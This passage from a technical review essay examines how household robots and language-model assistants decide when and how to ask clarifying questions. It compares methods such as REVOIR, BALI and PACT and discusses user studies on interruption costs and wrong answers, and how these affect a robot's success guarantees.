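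The remedy is to account for costs when building the sets. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds sets that keep the coverage guarantee while minimising a cost the user specifies, and these sets often have a much lower cost than those from standard methods. For a robot, the cost could be 0 for a set with one option and 1 for any larger set, which would target interruptions directly. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to outcomes that depend on the action, so each action has its own set of likely outcomes.

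All of these methods need someone to set the penalties, and their coverage guarantee gives a missed soda and a missed bowl equal weight. Group-balanced calibration with a stricter error rate for dangerous requests would provide much of the benefit without a full list of penalties. RCIP needs no penalties because the user limits both the error rate and the help rate.

### Acting first and being corrected

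*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding whether an assistant should ask a question or act. A language model lists what the person might mean and gives each meaning a weight. It then simulates the person's answers to several possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant would do after each answer. If the person can correct the assistant, the model also simulates what they would say after an action, since acting and seeing whether they object is sometimes the easiest way to find out what they want. The assistant asks only if the value of the best question, minus the charge for asking it, is greater than the value of acting now.

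In household planning tasks where another language model played the user, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on answering ambiguous questions, users could easily correct the assistant, and REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. For a household robot, this reasoning would apply to the soda but not to the metal bowl, which could start a fire before anyone corrected the mistake.

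REVOIR also differs from methods that choose the question that reduces uncertainty most. Asking "is the soup for lunch or for dinner?" might halve the robot's uncertainty about the person's plans, but the question is useless if the robot would heat the same bowl either way.

### BALI: uncertainty against a price that falls with time

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, December 2025) introduced BALI, a method for a robot that cooks with a person. The person says something like "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water. The robot keeps a list of possible dishes with a probability for each, updates it as it watches, and takes turns with the person.

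The robot measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when it is sure of the dish and log n when n dishes are equally likely. It asks if

H > C × log n,

where C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking twice in quick succession.

As an invented example, suppose C falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over six steps. The robot assigns a probability of 90% to red sauce and 10% to white sauce, so H is about 0.47 times log 2. Three steps after its last question, C is 0.6, which is above 0.47, so the robot doesn't ask. Five steps after, C is 0.4, which is below 0.47, so it asks.

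This rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The robot's uncertainty is the same whether the person would mildly dislike the wrong sauce or be allergic to it. The formula uses the robot's total uncertainty, including any part that no available question would reduce, although Ghose and colleagues describe the robot as asking when the expected information outweighs the interruption. Expected information matters only in the next step, when the robot chooses what to ask.

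The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions covering 30 recipes. The simulated person never made a mistake, and the researchers counted the extra steps the robot caused. With a small language model and no list of recipes, the robot caused 4.90 extra steps per session without questions and 4.10 with them. With a larger model and questions, it caused 3.12. The robot asked 1.94 questions per session on average, and its top guess about the dish was right 75–79% of the time, up from 57.5%.

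Combining words with observed actions reduced extra steps far more than asking did, since competing methods caused 11 to 13 of them. If the 4.90 also comes from the small model, 1.94 questions saved 0.8 of a step, so a question was worthwhile only if it burdened the person by less than about 0.4 of a cooking step. In another test, where the robot knew every recipe and many ways to make each one, asking 1.23 questions per session reduced its extra steps from 0.12 to none, or about ten questions for every step saved.

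Ghose and colleagues based the falling charge on earlier work on communication between people and robots. Their main text gives the formula but no values, so readers can't tell how large the charge was. They also ran three demonstrations on a physical robot arm with members of their research group, who spoke their actions aloud. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing per step, which may have bothered people more than the questions.

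### PACT: one score for accuracy and questions

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, study a robot that helps the same household for days and should need fewer questions as it learns people's routines. They combine accuracy and questions in a single score, which they call clarification utility:

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

The formula makes questions very expensive. The table compares three hypothetical robots using PACT's score and the total cost of 100 steps, with 20 for a mistake and 1 for a question:

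| Robot | Accuracy | Questions per step | PACT's score | Total cost of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks often | 95% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 167 |
| Asks seldom | 85% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 320 |
| Never asks | 72% | 0 | 0.72 | 560 |

PACT's score ranks the robots in the opposite order from total cost. A robot that asks 0.67 questions per step can't score above 0.60, even if it never makes a mistake. Under the expected-loss rule, if a mistake counts for more than 4.7 questions, the robot that asks often does better than the one that seldom asks.

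One more question raises the score only if its chance of turning a failure into a success is higher than the current score. At a score of 0.71, the robot should ask only when its chance of error is above 71%. This implied penalty for asking rises as the robot improves. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalizes every question equally, but not that the penalty is so high.

The researchers tested the score in a household simulator with five homes and ten simulated people. Each day had 12 hourly steps. The robot watched the person begin an activity, then worked out how to help, and could ask about the person's overall intention, the specific task or both. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding when to ask, some based on prompts and some trained at the end of each day.

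Robots that could ask questions generally helped better than robots that couldn't, especially when the person or the home changed from day to day. A prompt with two worked examples produced high accuracy but the most questions. Two trained versions were nearly as accurate and asked fewer questions. An uncertainty-based prompting method had some of the best scores on later days despite lower average accuracy, as one would expect when the score penalizes questions so heavily.

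The training also involved a price. In the main version, the robot earns 1 for rightly acting alone, −1 for wrongly acting alone, 1 − c for a needed question and −c for an unnecessary one. If its chance of error is p, acting earns 1 − 2p on average and asking earns p − c, so asking is better only if

p > (1 + c) / 3.

Even when questions carry no penalty, the robot does best to act unless its chance of error exceeds one third. A second trained version uses the expected-loss rule, asking when the estimated need for help exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for an error. The paper by He and colleagues lists the learning rate and batch size but gives no value for any of these penalties.

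### Choosing a question that is easy to answer

Once a robot has decided to interrupt someone, it should ask the question that will give it the most information. Suppose a shelf holds three books, one red, one orange and one white, and two of them are large. If each book is equally likely to be the one the person wants, asking about colour identifies it every time and yields 1.58 bits of information. Asking about size yields 0.92 bits, because the answer "large" leaves two books.

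In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (October 2026), Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh added a second criterion. When several features are equally informative, their program asks about the one people find easiest to recall. To rank the features, they showed pictures of objects to 1,200 people online, who closed the picture and then ordered the features by how memorable and useful they were. Printed text came first for books, drinks and snacks, colour for cups and bins, and shape for stuffed toys. Size came last for every type of object.

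They then tested the questions on 120 photographed scenes, with people answering online. Their method led to the right object 88.5% of the time. The rate was 79.4% for a vision-language model that wrote its own question and 73.7% for one that had to choose a single feature itself. People also ranked the new method's questions as the easiest to answer.

The comparison doesn't show how much the ease ranking contributed, because the researchers didn't test a version that used information alone and broke ties at random. Each test stopped after one question, and they used only scenes where one good question could resolve the uncertainty.

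### Using what the robot already knows about a person

A robot can sometimes replace an open question with a good suggestion. PARAssist, which Aliasghari and Nejat presented in August 2026, learns which chores a person prefers to hand over. A vision-language model watches the person and rates each task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down or lifting. A simple statistical model then compares the tasks the person did alone with those they gave to the robot.

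When a vague request arrives, the program lists possible tasks and gives each a score:

score = relevance to the situation × likelihood that this person would want help with it.

In three scenarios, the system watched videos of household activities and received eight clear requests. Then the person stood at the washing machine and said "help me with the laundry". When the person had asked for help only with high objects, the system most often suggested taking a garment down from the top of the dryer. When another person had avoided bending, it most often suggested picking up a sock from the floor.

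In 29 of 30 trials, the research team judged at least one of the top two suggestions both useful for the laundry and suited to the person. Without the preference model, neither suggestion suited the person in 7 of 10 trials of the first scenario and 6 of 10 trials of the third. These trials repeated the same videos, so they show how consistent the software is, not how well it would suit different people. Listing the options took about a minute, and quicker settings gave worse suggestions.

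Aliasghari and Nejat also tried a robot at a university reception desk, with members of their own research group acting as the receptionist and visitors. They plan studies with users. PARAssist makes the robot's question easier to answer, but the person still has to confirm a suggestion. It also assumes that people hand over the tasks they find hard, but someone may do their own lifting for exercise.

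### Assumed prices and assumed people

Researchers have set the penalty for a question in several ways. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) mentions basing it on answering time, the number of similar questions a person has already seen and how easy the question is to understand. In that work, the robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the information it expects to gain.

In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how useful different clues are in human-written navigation instructions, then used the ratings to set a charge for each type of question. The charges range from 0.103 for confirming that an object is the right one to 0.240 for asking which way to go. Each question reduces the credit for a successful search, so one question about appearance and one confirmation lower it from 1 to 0.75. The charges are reproducible, but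 they reflect how much the robot learns, not how much effort the person makes. Confirmation has the lowest charge, yet the person may have to get up to look at the object, whereas they could give directions from the sofa.

The trouble a question causes a person is hard to estimate, since *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) found that people rated an interrupting robot as much less helpful even when their own work barely suffered.

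Even when the charge for each question is assumed, a simulation can compare methods under identical conditions and find the charge at which the best choice changes. Pathak and Krishna do this by testing charges from 1 to 10. A result that holds across that range is more informative than one obtained at a single undisclosed charge.

How the simulated person behaves matters as much as the charge for each question. In PACT's simulator, the person's reply gives the robot the true intention or task. He and colleagues cite checks that the simulated people's routines resemble real people's, but those checks don't cover how people answer questions or when they tire of them.

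Pathak and Krishna tested how much the wording of answers matters. At first their simulated person named the cause in almost the same words as the robot's list of options. They then repeated the test with the same answers in more natural language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". One model's success after asking fell from 79% to 54%, and another's from 77% to 48%, while two others hardly changed. If the penalty is 3 for a question and 10 for a wrong repair, a robot that is right 40% of the time on its own should ask if answers raise its success to 79%, but act without asking if they raise it only to 54%.

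## Experiments with people who are asked

Researchers using simulations have to assume how much a question burdens the person who answers it, but experiments with people can measure that burden in seconds, mistakes and ratings of annoyance. The results make it less clear that robots should ask as little as possible. They also give reasons to doubt that people always answer correctly, which KnowNo's success bound requires.

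### Questions that save the person work

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied how a household robot could learn facts that only its owner knows, such as which mug belongs to whom. The person wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. In a laboratory laid out like a home, 18 people each did three rounds of tidying, with five objects per round. In one round the robot asked about the objects while the person put them away. In another it saved its questions until the tidying was over. In the third it asked nothing, and the person decided what to tell it. The robot could ask up to three questions per object, and the order of the rounds varied between participants.

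After each round, the participants rated several burdens on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Burden | Robot asks during the task | Robot asks afterwards | Person leads | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 | None overall |
| Watching for gaps in the robot's knowledge | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 | Worse when the person leads |
| Recalling how they had handled an object | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 | Worse when the robot asks afterwards |
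| Overall workload | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.13 | None |

The evidence that questions during the task interrupted people more is weak. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the first row about one time in ten (p = 0.096). Comparing questions during the task directly with questions afterwards gives p = 0.046, but this is one of three such comparisons, and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for all three. The evidence on watching for gaps is much stronger. Ratings were nearly two points higher when the person led than with questions during the task (p = 0.007) or afterwards (p = 0.002). The recall result is based on a single item, because the three items meant to measure that burden were inconsistent with one another.

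A help rate counts every question as a burden on people but leaves out the burden of a robot's silence. In this study, when the robot stayed silent, participants had to guess what it needed to know. They said they didn't know what to teach it and worried about leaving something out. One preferred a few interruptions to worrying afterwards. Eleven of the 18 liked it best when the robot asked questions during the task, and only two preferred the round they led themselves.

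Hu and colleagues told participants to teach the robot, so participants knew they had a job to do. Someone who wants lunch heated may not think about what the robot knows until it picks up the wrong bowl. But a person who knows that their robot seldom asks has to spell out every detail in advance or keep an eye on it, and the help rate includes neither kind of effort. Minimising questions could therefore increase the total work.

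A robot's silence can also be hard to interpret. One participant couldn't tell whether the robot had skipped a topic because it didn't need the information or by oversight. KnowNo's robot poses the same problem, since it acts without asking whenever it has only one option, whether that option is right or wrong.

### When to ask

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured how the timing of an interruption affects people working at a computer. They gave 50 people main tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. Occasionally a different task of about 20 seconds appeared, such as choosing a headline for a news summary. It appeared in the middle of a main task for half of the participants and between two main tasks for the other half, so both groups did the same amount of work.

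The group interrupted in mid-task took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors, and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Their anxiety also rose twice as much. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001) published earlier results from the same 50 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Bailey and Konstan conclude that a delay of a few seconds, until the person finishes what they are doing, can remove much of the disruption. A kitchen robot could wait until its owner has finished chopping an onion. The benefit may differ for a robot's questions, because the interrupting tasks in the study were unrelated to the main ones. A person who has just asked for a bowl probably still has it in mind when the robot asks about it.

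In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues studied questions from a robot that works on the same task as the person. Thirty students aged 18 to 22 memorised ten words, walked to one of four stations and wrote the words down. Each station needed a different pen, which the robot fetched. A hidden operator drove the robot and had it ask where the student was going. Each student did one round without a question, then 15 rounds with a question that varied in wording, timing and distance.

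The questions hardly affected memory. Students recalled about 75% of the words with or without them, and only one of 27 comparisons of memory performance was significant, about what chance would produce. Yet students rated the robot less helpful whenever it asked, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. Tiredness or fading novelty may explain some of that drop, because the round without a question always came first. The operator also brought the right pen whatever the student answered, so a question could never improve the result.

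It made no significant difference whether the robot asked at the start of the walk or in the middle. The students were holding ten words in memory at both moments and neither was a natural break, so this result doesn't contradict Bailey and Konstan.

Distance did matter in one case. When the robot asked from five metres away, students found it significantly more distracting than in the silent round, but not when it asked from nearer. Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close, even if the question may prove unnecessary, to avoid having to ask from further away later. Following that advice would mean deliberately raising the help rate. However, the robot's loudspeaker played at the same volume throughout, so students five metres away may have found it distracting because they struggled to hear it.

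A robot can also try to judge whether someone is free. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) tested a mobile robot that predicts how interruptible a person is and uses the prediction to decide when to interrupt. In a large user study, people kept up their own performance despite the interruptions, and the robot did its task better when it timed them this way.

A robot can choose a good moment to ask and still ask too late. One participant in *EgoAsk* had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. The computing delay in Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot would be long enough for the robot to miss a natural break and interrupt the next task. Hu and colleagues suggest that the robot check again just before speaking whether the question still fits what the person is doing.

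### How to ask

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that searches for one particular object, such as a cabinet, in a home that has several of them. It first explores until it has found about five candidates. Then it asks yes-or-no questions that divide the candidates, such as whether there is a TV on top, and drops those that don't fit the answer. In simulation it needed 2.2 questions per search. In two online experiments, people answered questions taken from the simulated searches, with a picture of the target object on the screen.

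In one experiment, 20 people answered yes-or-no questions with buttons and open questions by typing. The median answer took 2.69 seconds with buttons and 9.25 seconds with typing. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions.

Kwon and colleagues kept the number of questions that each method had asked in simulation, so the methods differed in how many questions they asked as well as in their form. Over five objects, each person answered 13 yes-or-no questions and 27 open ones. At the median speeds, answering would take about 7 seconds per object for the yes-or-no questions and 50 for the open ones. Some of the preference for yes-or-no questions must come from there being about half as many, and some from not having to type. Spoken answers would probably narrow the gap.

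The real answers were also much shorter than the simulated ones. When a language model played the user, its answers to open questions added up to about 460 tokens per search. When people typed the answers, 89% had at most three words. Simulations with long user answers therefore exaggerate the effort of answering an open question.

Mannem and colleagues found some evidence, using a physical robot, that open questions are more demanding. Asking "What station are you going to?" raised distraction ratings significantly, but asking about a specific station or shape did not.

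In the other online experiment, 20 people compared getting three yes-or-no questions together, after a wait of nearly three minutes, with getting them about a minute apart. Participants could do something else while they waited, and a sound told them when a question was ready. Fourteen preferred getting the questions together. This is weak evidence because, with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

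In *EgoAsk*, by contrast, most people preferred questions spread through the task to a batch at the end. The difference may come from what the questions were about. The people tidying were holding the object in question, and a batch at the end made them remember what they had done with it. The online participants always had the picture in front of them and were busy with something unrelated. If so, a robot would do best to ask about an object while the person is using it and to save up unrelated questions.

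### When people give wrong answers

Whatever its form, a question prevents a failure only if the person answers it correctly. To see what happens when some answers are wrong, let h be the help rate, and let a be the share of questions answered correctly when the right option is in the prediction set. A task can then fail in two ways:

- The prediction set leaves out the right option, which happens in at most a share ε of scenes.
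- The set contains the right option and the robot asks, but the person gives a wrong answer. This happens in at most a share h × (1 − a) of scenes.

The total failure rate can't exceed the sum of the two:

failure rate ≤ ε + h × (1 − a).

If ε is 0.15, people answer correctly 95% of the time, and the help rate is 0.67 (as in KnowNo's kitchen trials), the failure rate is at most 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 0.18. Wrong answers therefore lower the guaranteed success rate from 85% to about 82%. The table gives the guarantee for other values.

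| Right answers | Robot asks in 20% of scenes | Robot asks in 67% of scenes | Robot asks in 92% of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| 90% | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| 80% | 81% | 72% | 67% |

The more often a robot asks for help, the more it depends on its owner to answer carefully, so two robots with the same error target can have quite different guarantees in practice.

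With 400 calibration scenes, KnowNo's Beta correction lowers the average miss rate to about 11%, so adding 3.4 points for wrong answers gives 14.4%, still under the 15% limit. But the wrong answers leave much less protection against unlucky calibration sets. If 5% of answers are wrong, up to about a third of calibration sets could leave the robot above the limit.

In a plan of several steps, the h in h × (1 − a) becomes the average number of questions per task. KnowNo's sorting robot asks about 1.7 questions per task, so if 5% of the answers are wrong, its guarantee falls from 75% to about 66%.

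An engineer can compensate by choosing a smaller ε, but the robot then asks more often and gets more wrong answers. Even if it asks every time, the failure rate is still 1 − a. So if a user's answers are right 95% of the time, questions alone can't guarantee success in 98% of scenes. Asking also makes failure more likely whenever the robot's best guess is more likely to be right than the person's answer.

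The formula needs a value for a, but the studies of robot questions described above don't report how often people answered correctly. Hu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their experiment. In Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh's test with photographed scenes, the best method missed the right object 11.5% of the time, which gives a rough upper limit on wrong answers. That figure includes the program's mistakes, so people's own errors were probably rarer.

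The error rate may also depend on how the robot asks, which Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*. A question can mislead if it assumes something false, such as "Should I use the blue bowl?" when the person doesn't want a bowl. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that witnesses had not seen. When the interviewer was a person, the witnesses' recall accuracy was 40% lower than that of witnesses who heard no misinformation. When a small humanoid robot followed the same script, the false details had no effect. This is mildly reassuring, although remembering a scene is different from telling a robot what you want.

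Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers in simulation. Their robot found the right object in 23.7% of searches when the artificial user answered normally. The rate fell to 19.9% when a program reversed 10% of the answers, and to 17.1% when it reversed 20%. These drops were close to the worst case, since at 2.2 questions per search the rates would be about 19% and 15% if every reversed answer ruined a search. Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions do this much harm because a single one removes the target from the list, and the robot cannot put it back.

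Answers of "I don't know" did less harm. When they made up 20% of answers, the robot still succeeded in 21.2% of searches, because it went on to another question. A robot that lets people say they aren't sure will ask a little more often but fail at fewer tasks.

People can also make mistakes when the right option isn't in the prediction set. If they pick the closest option instead of stopping the robot, the guarantee still holds, but a harmless halt becomes a wrong action. In the hazard test by Liang and colleagues, this could raise the share of KnowNo's failures that are wrong actions from about half to nearly all. Reading out a "none of these" option with the others should make this mistake less likely.

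### Mistakes that the person has to notice

A robot can ask only about mistakes it suspects it might make. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) tests a way for people to report the others. A robot took orders and served items in a mock restaurant, and customers pressed a button if it did something wrong. The press signaled only that something had failed. A language model then inferred the likely mistake from the order and the steps taken so far, and made a new plan.

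Without the button, the robot served the right items in 21 of 38 trials, or 55%. With it, the robot succeeded in 43 of 50, or 86%. Only eight of those 43 successes followed a press of the button. Counting those eight as failures gives 35 of 50, or 70%, so about half of the improvement came from something else, such as chance or differences between the two groups of customers. The fairest measure of the button is that pressing it fixed eight of the 15 orders that went wrong at first.

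People also rated the robot as less worrying with the button than without it, at 2.2 compared with 3.1 on a five-point scale. Each condition had 36 different people, and Terashima and colleagues don't test whether the difference could be due to chance. They cite Mannem and colleagues as showing that the timing, wording and distance of a question all affect people's performance, but that study found almost no such effect.

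KnowNo acted wrongly without asking for help in about 8% of scenes in the hazard test. If a household button rescued about half of these mistakes, it would save about four percentage points, slightly more than is lost when 5% of answers are wrong. But even at an event where customers were watching closely, some didn't notice that the robot had failed, and children were especially likely not to press the button. Someone in another room would catch fewer mistakes, and someone who stays to watch takes on the monitoring work that *EgoAsk* found burdensome.

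Being asked a question may also make people less watchful. The evidence comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 180 people and a chat assistant, not a robot. Each person received written recommendations for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. For example, the assistant recommended a lock that took two weeks to arrive when the buyer needed it within a week.

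| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the flaw in a follow-up request | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences are significant except the one in naming the flaw. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in it was no higher. They accepted more of everything, good and bad, which suggests that they checked less but didn't become worse at telling good from bad.

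The effect was strongest for the parts the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when its flaw was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. In the lock example, the assistant might ask whether the buyer wants to install the lock themselves, follow the answer, and still miss the deadline. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting an answer tailored to one's preferences, since the two always occurred together.

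A robot might have a similar effect. Once it has asked "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" and received an answer, its owner may stop paying attention and not notice that it has set the microwave for 20 minutes. KnowNo's guarantee would still hold, because it doesn't depend on people catching mistakes. But people do catch some mistakes, and the robot's questions could lead them to catch fewer. The effect could be weaker with a robot, though, because a misplaced bowl is easier to notice than a wrong delivery date in a paragraph of text.

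One remedy is for the robot to state what it has understood so the person can check it. A participant in *EgoAsk* complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't show what the robot had stored. A specific statement, such as "I'll heat the plastic bowl for two minutes", takes a few seconds to hear, needs no reply, and lets the person catch a mistake about the bowl or the time.

### From one session to months at home

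All of these experiments were short. The *EgoAsk* sessions lasted about an hour, and the typical participant in Kwon and colleagues' online experiments finished in under eight minutes. Most participants were young. Mannem and colleagues studied students, Hu and colleagues recruited people aged 19 to 33 around their laboratory, and Kwon and colleagues recruited coworkers and acquaintances in their twenties and thirties. People who volunteer for these studies are probably more patient with robots than the rest of their household.

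Participants in these robot studies also answered few questions, at most about 40 each. A robot that does ten tasks a day and asks in 67% of them would ask about 200 questions in a month. The studies can't show whether the 200th question is more annoying than the tenth, or whether people get used to answering.

Answers may get worse with time too. Someone cooking for three children has more reason than an experiment participant to say "yes" just to make the robot go away. If the share of right answers falls from 95% to 80% over a few months, a robot that asks in 67% of scenes loses about ten percentage points from its guarantee, even if its software doesn't change. But a robot that remembers answers should need to ask fewer questions, and its owner may learn which details to mention.

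The stakes are also different at home. The objects in *EgoAsk* belonged to the laboratory, and Hu and colleagues asked participants to imagine owning them. No participant in any of the experiments suffered a real loss from a robot's mistake. People might put up with more questions after a robot has broken something they care about, or they might stop giving it tasks. A help rate wouldn't show the second effect, because it is calculated only from the tasks that people still give.

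A longer study could place robots in homes for several weeks and record each question, whether the person was busy, what they answered, and whether they later corrected the robot. This would give a measured value of *a* for each week, which an engineer could use in the formula when setting the error target. Interviews with people who stopped using the robot would be just as useful, because the later records would not include their questions and answers.
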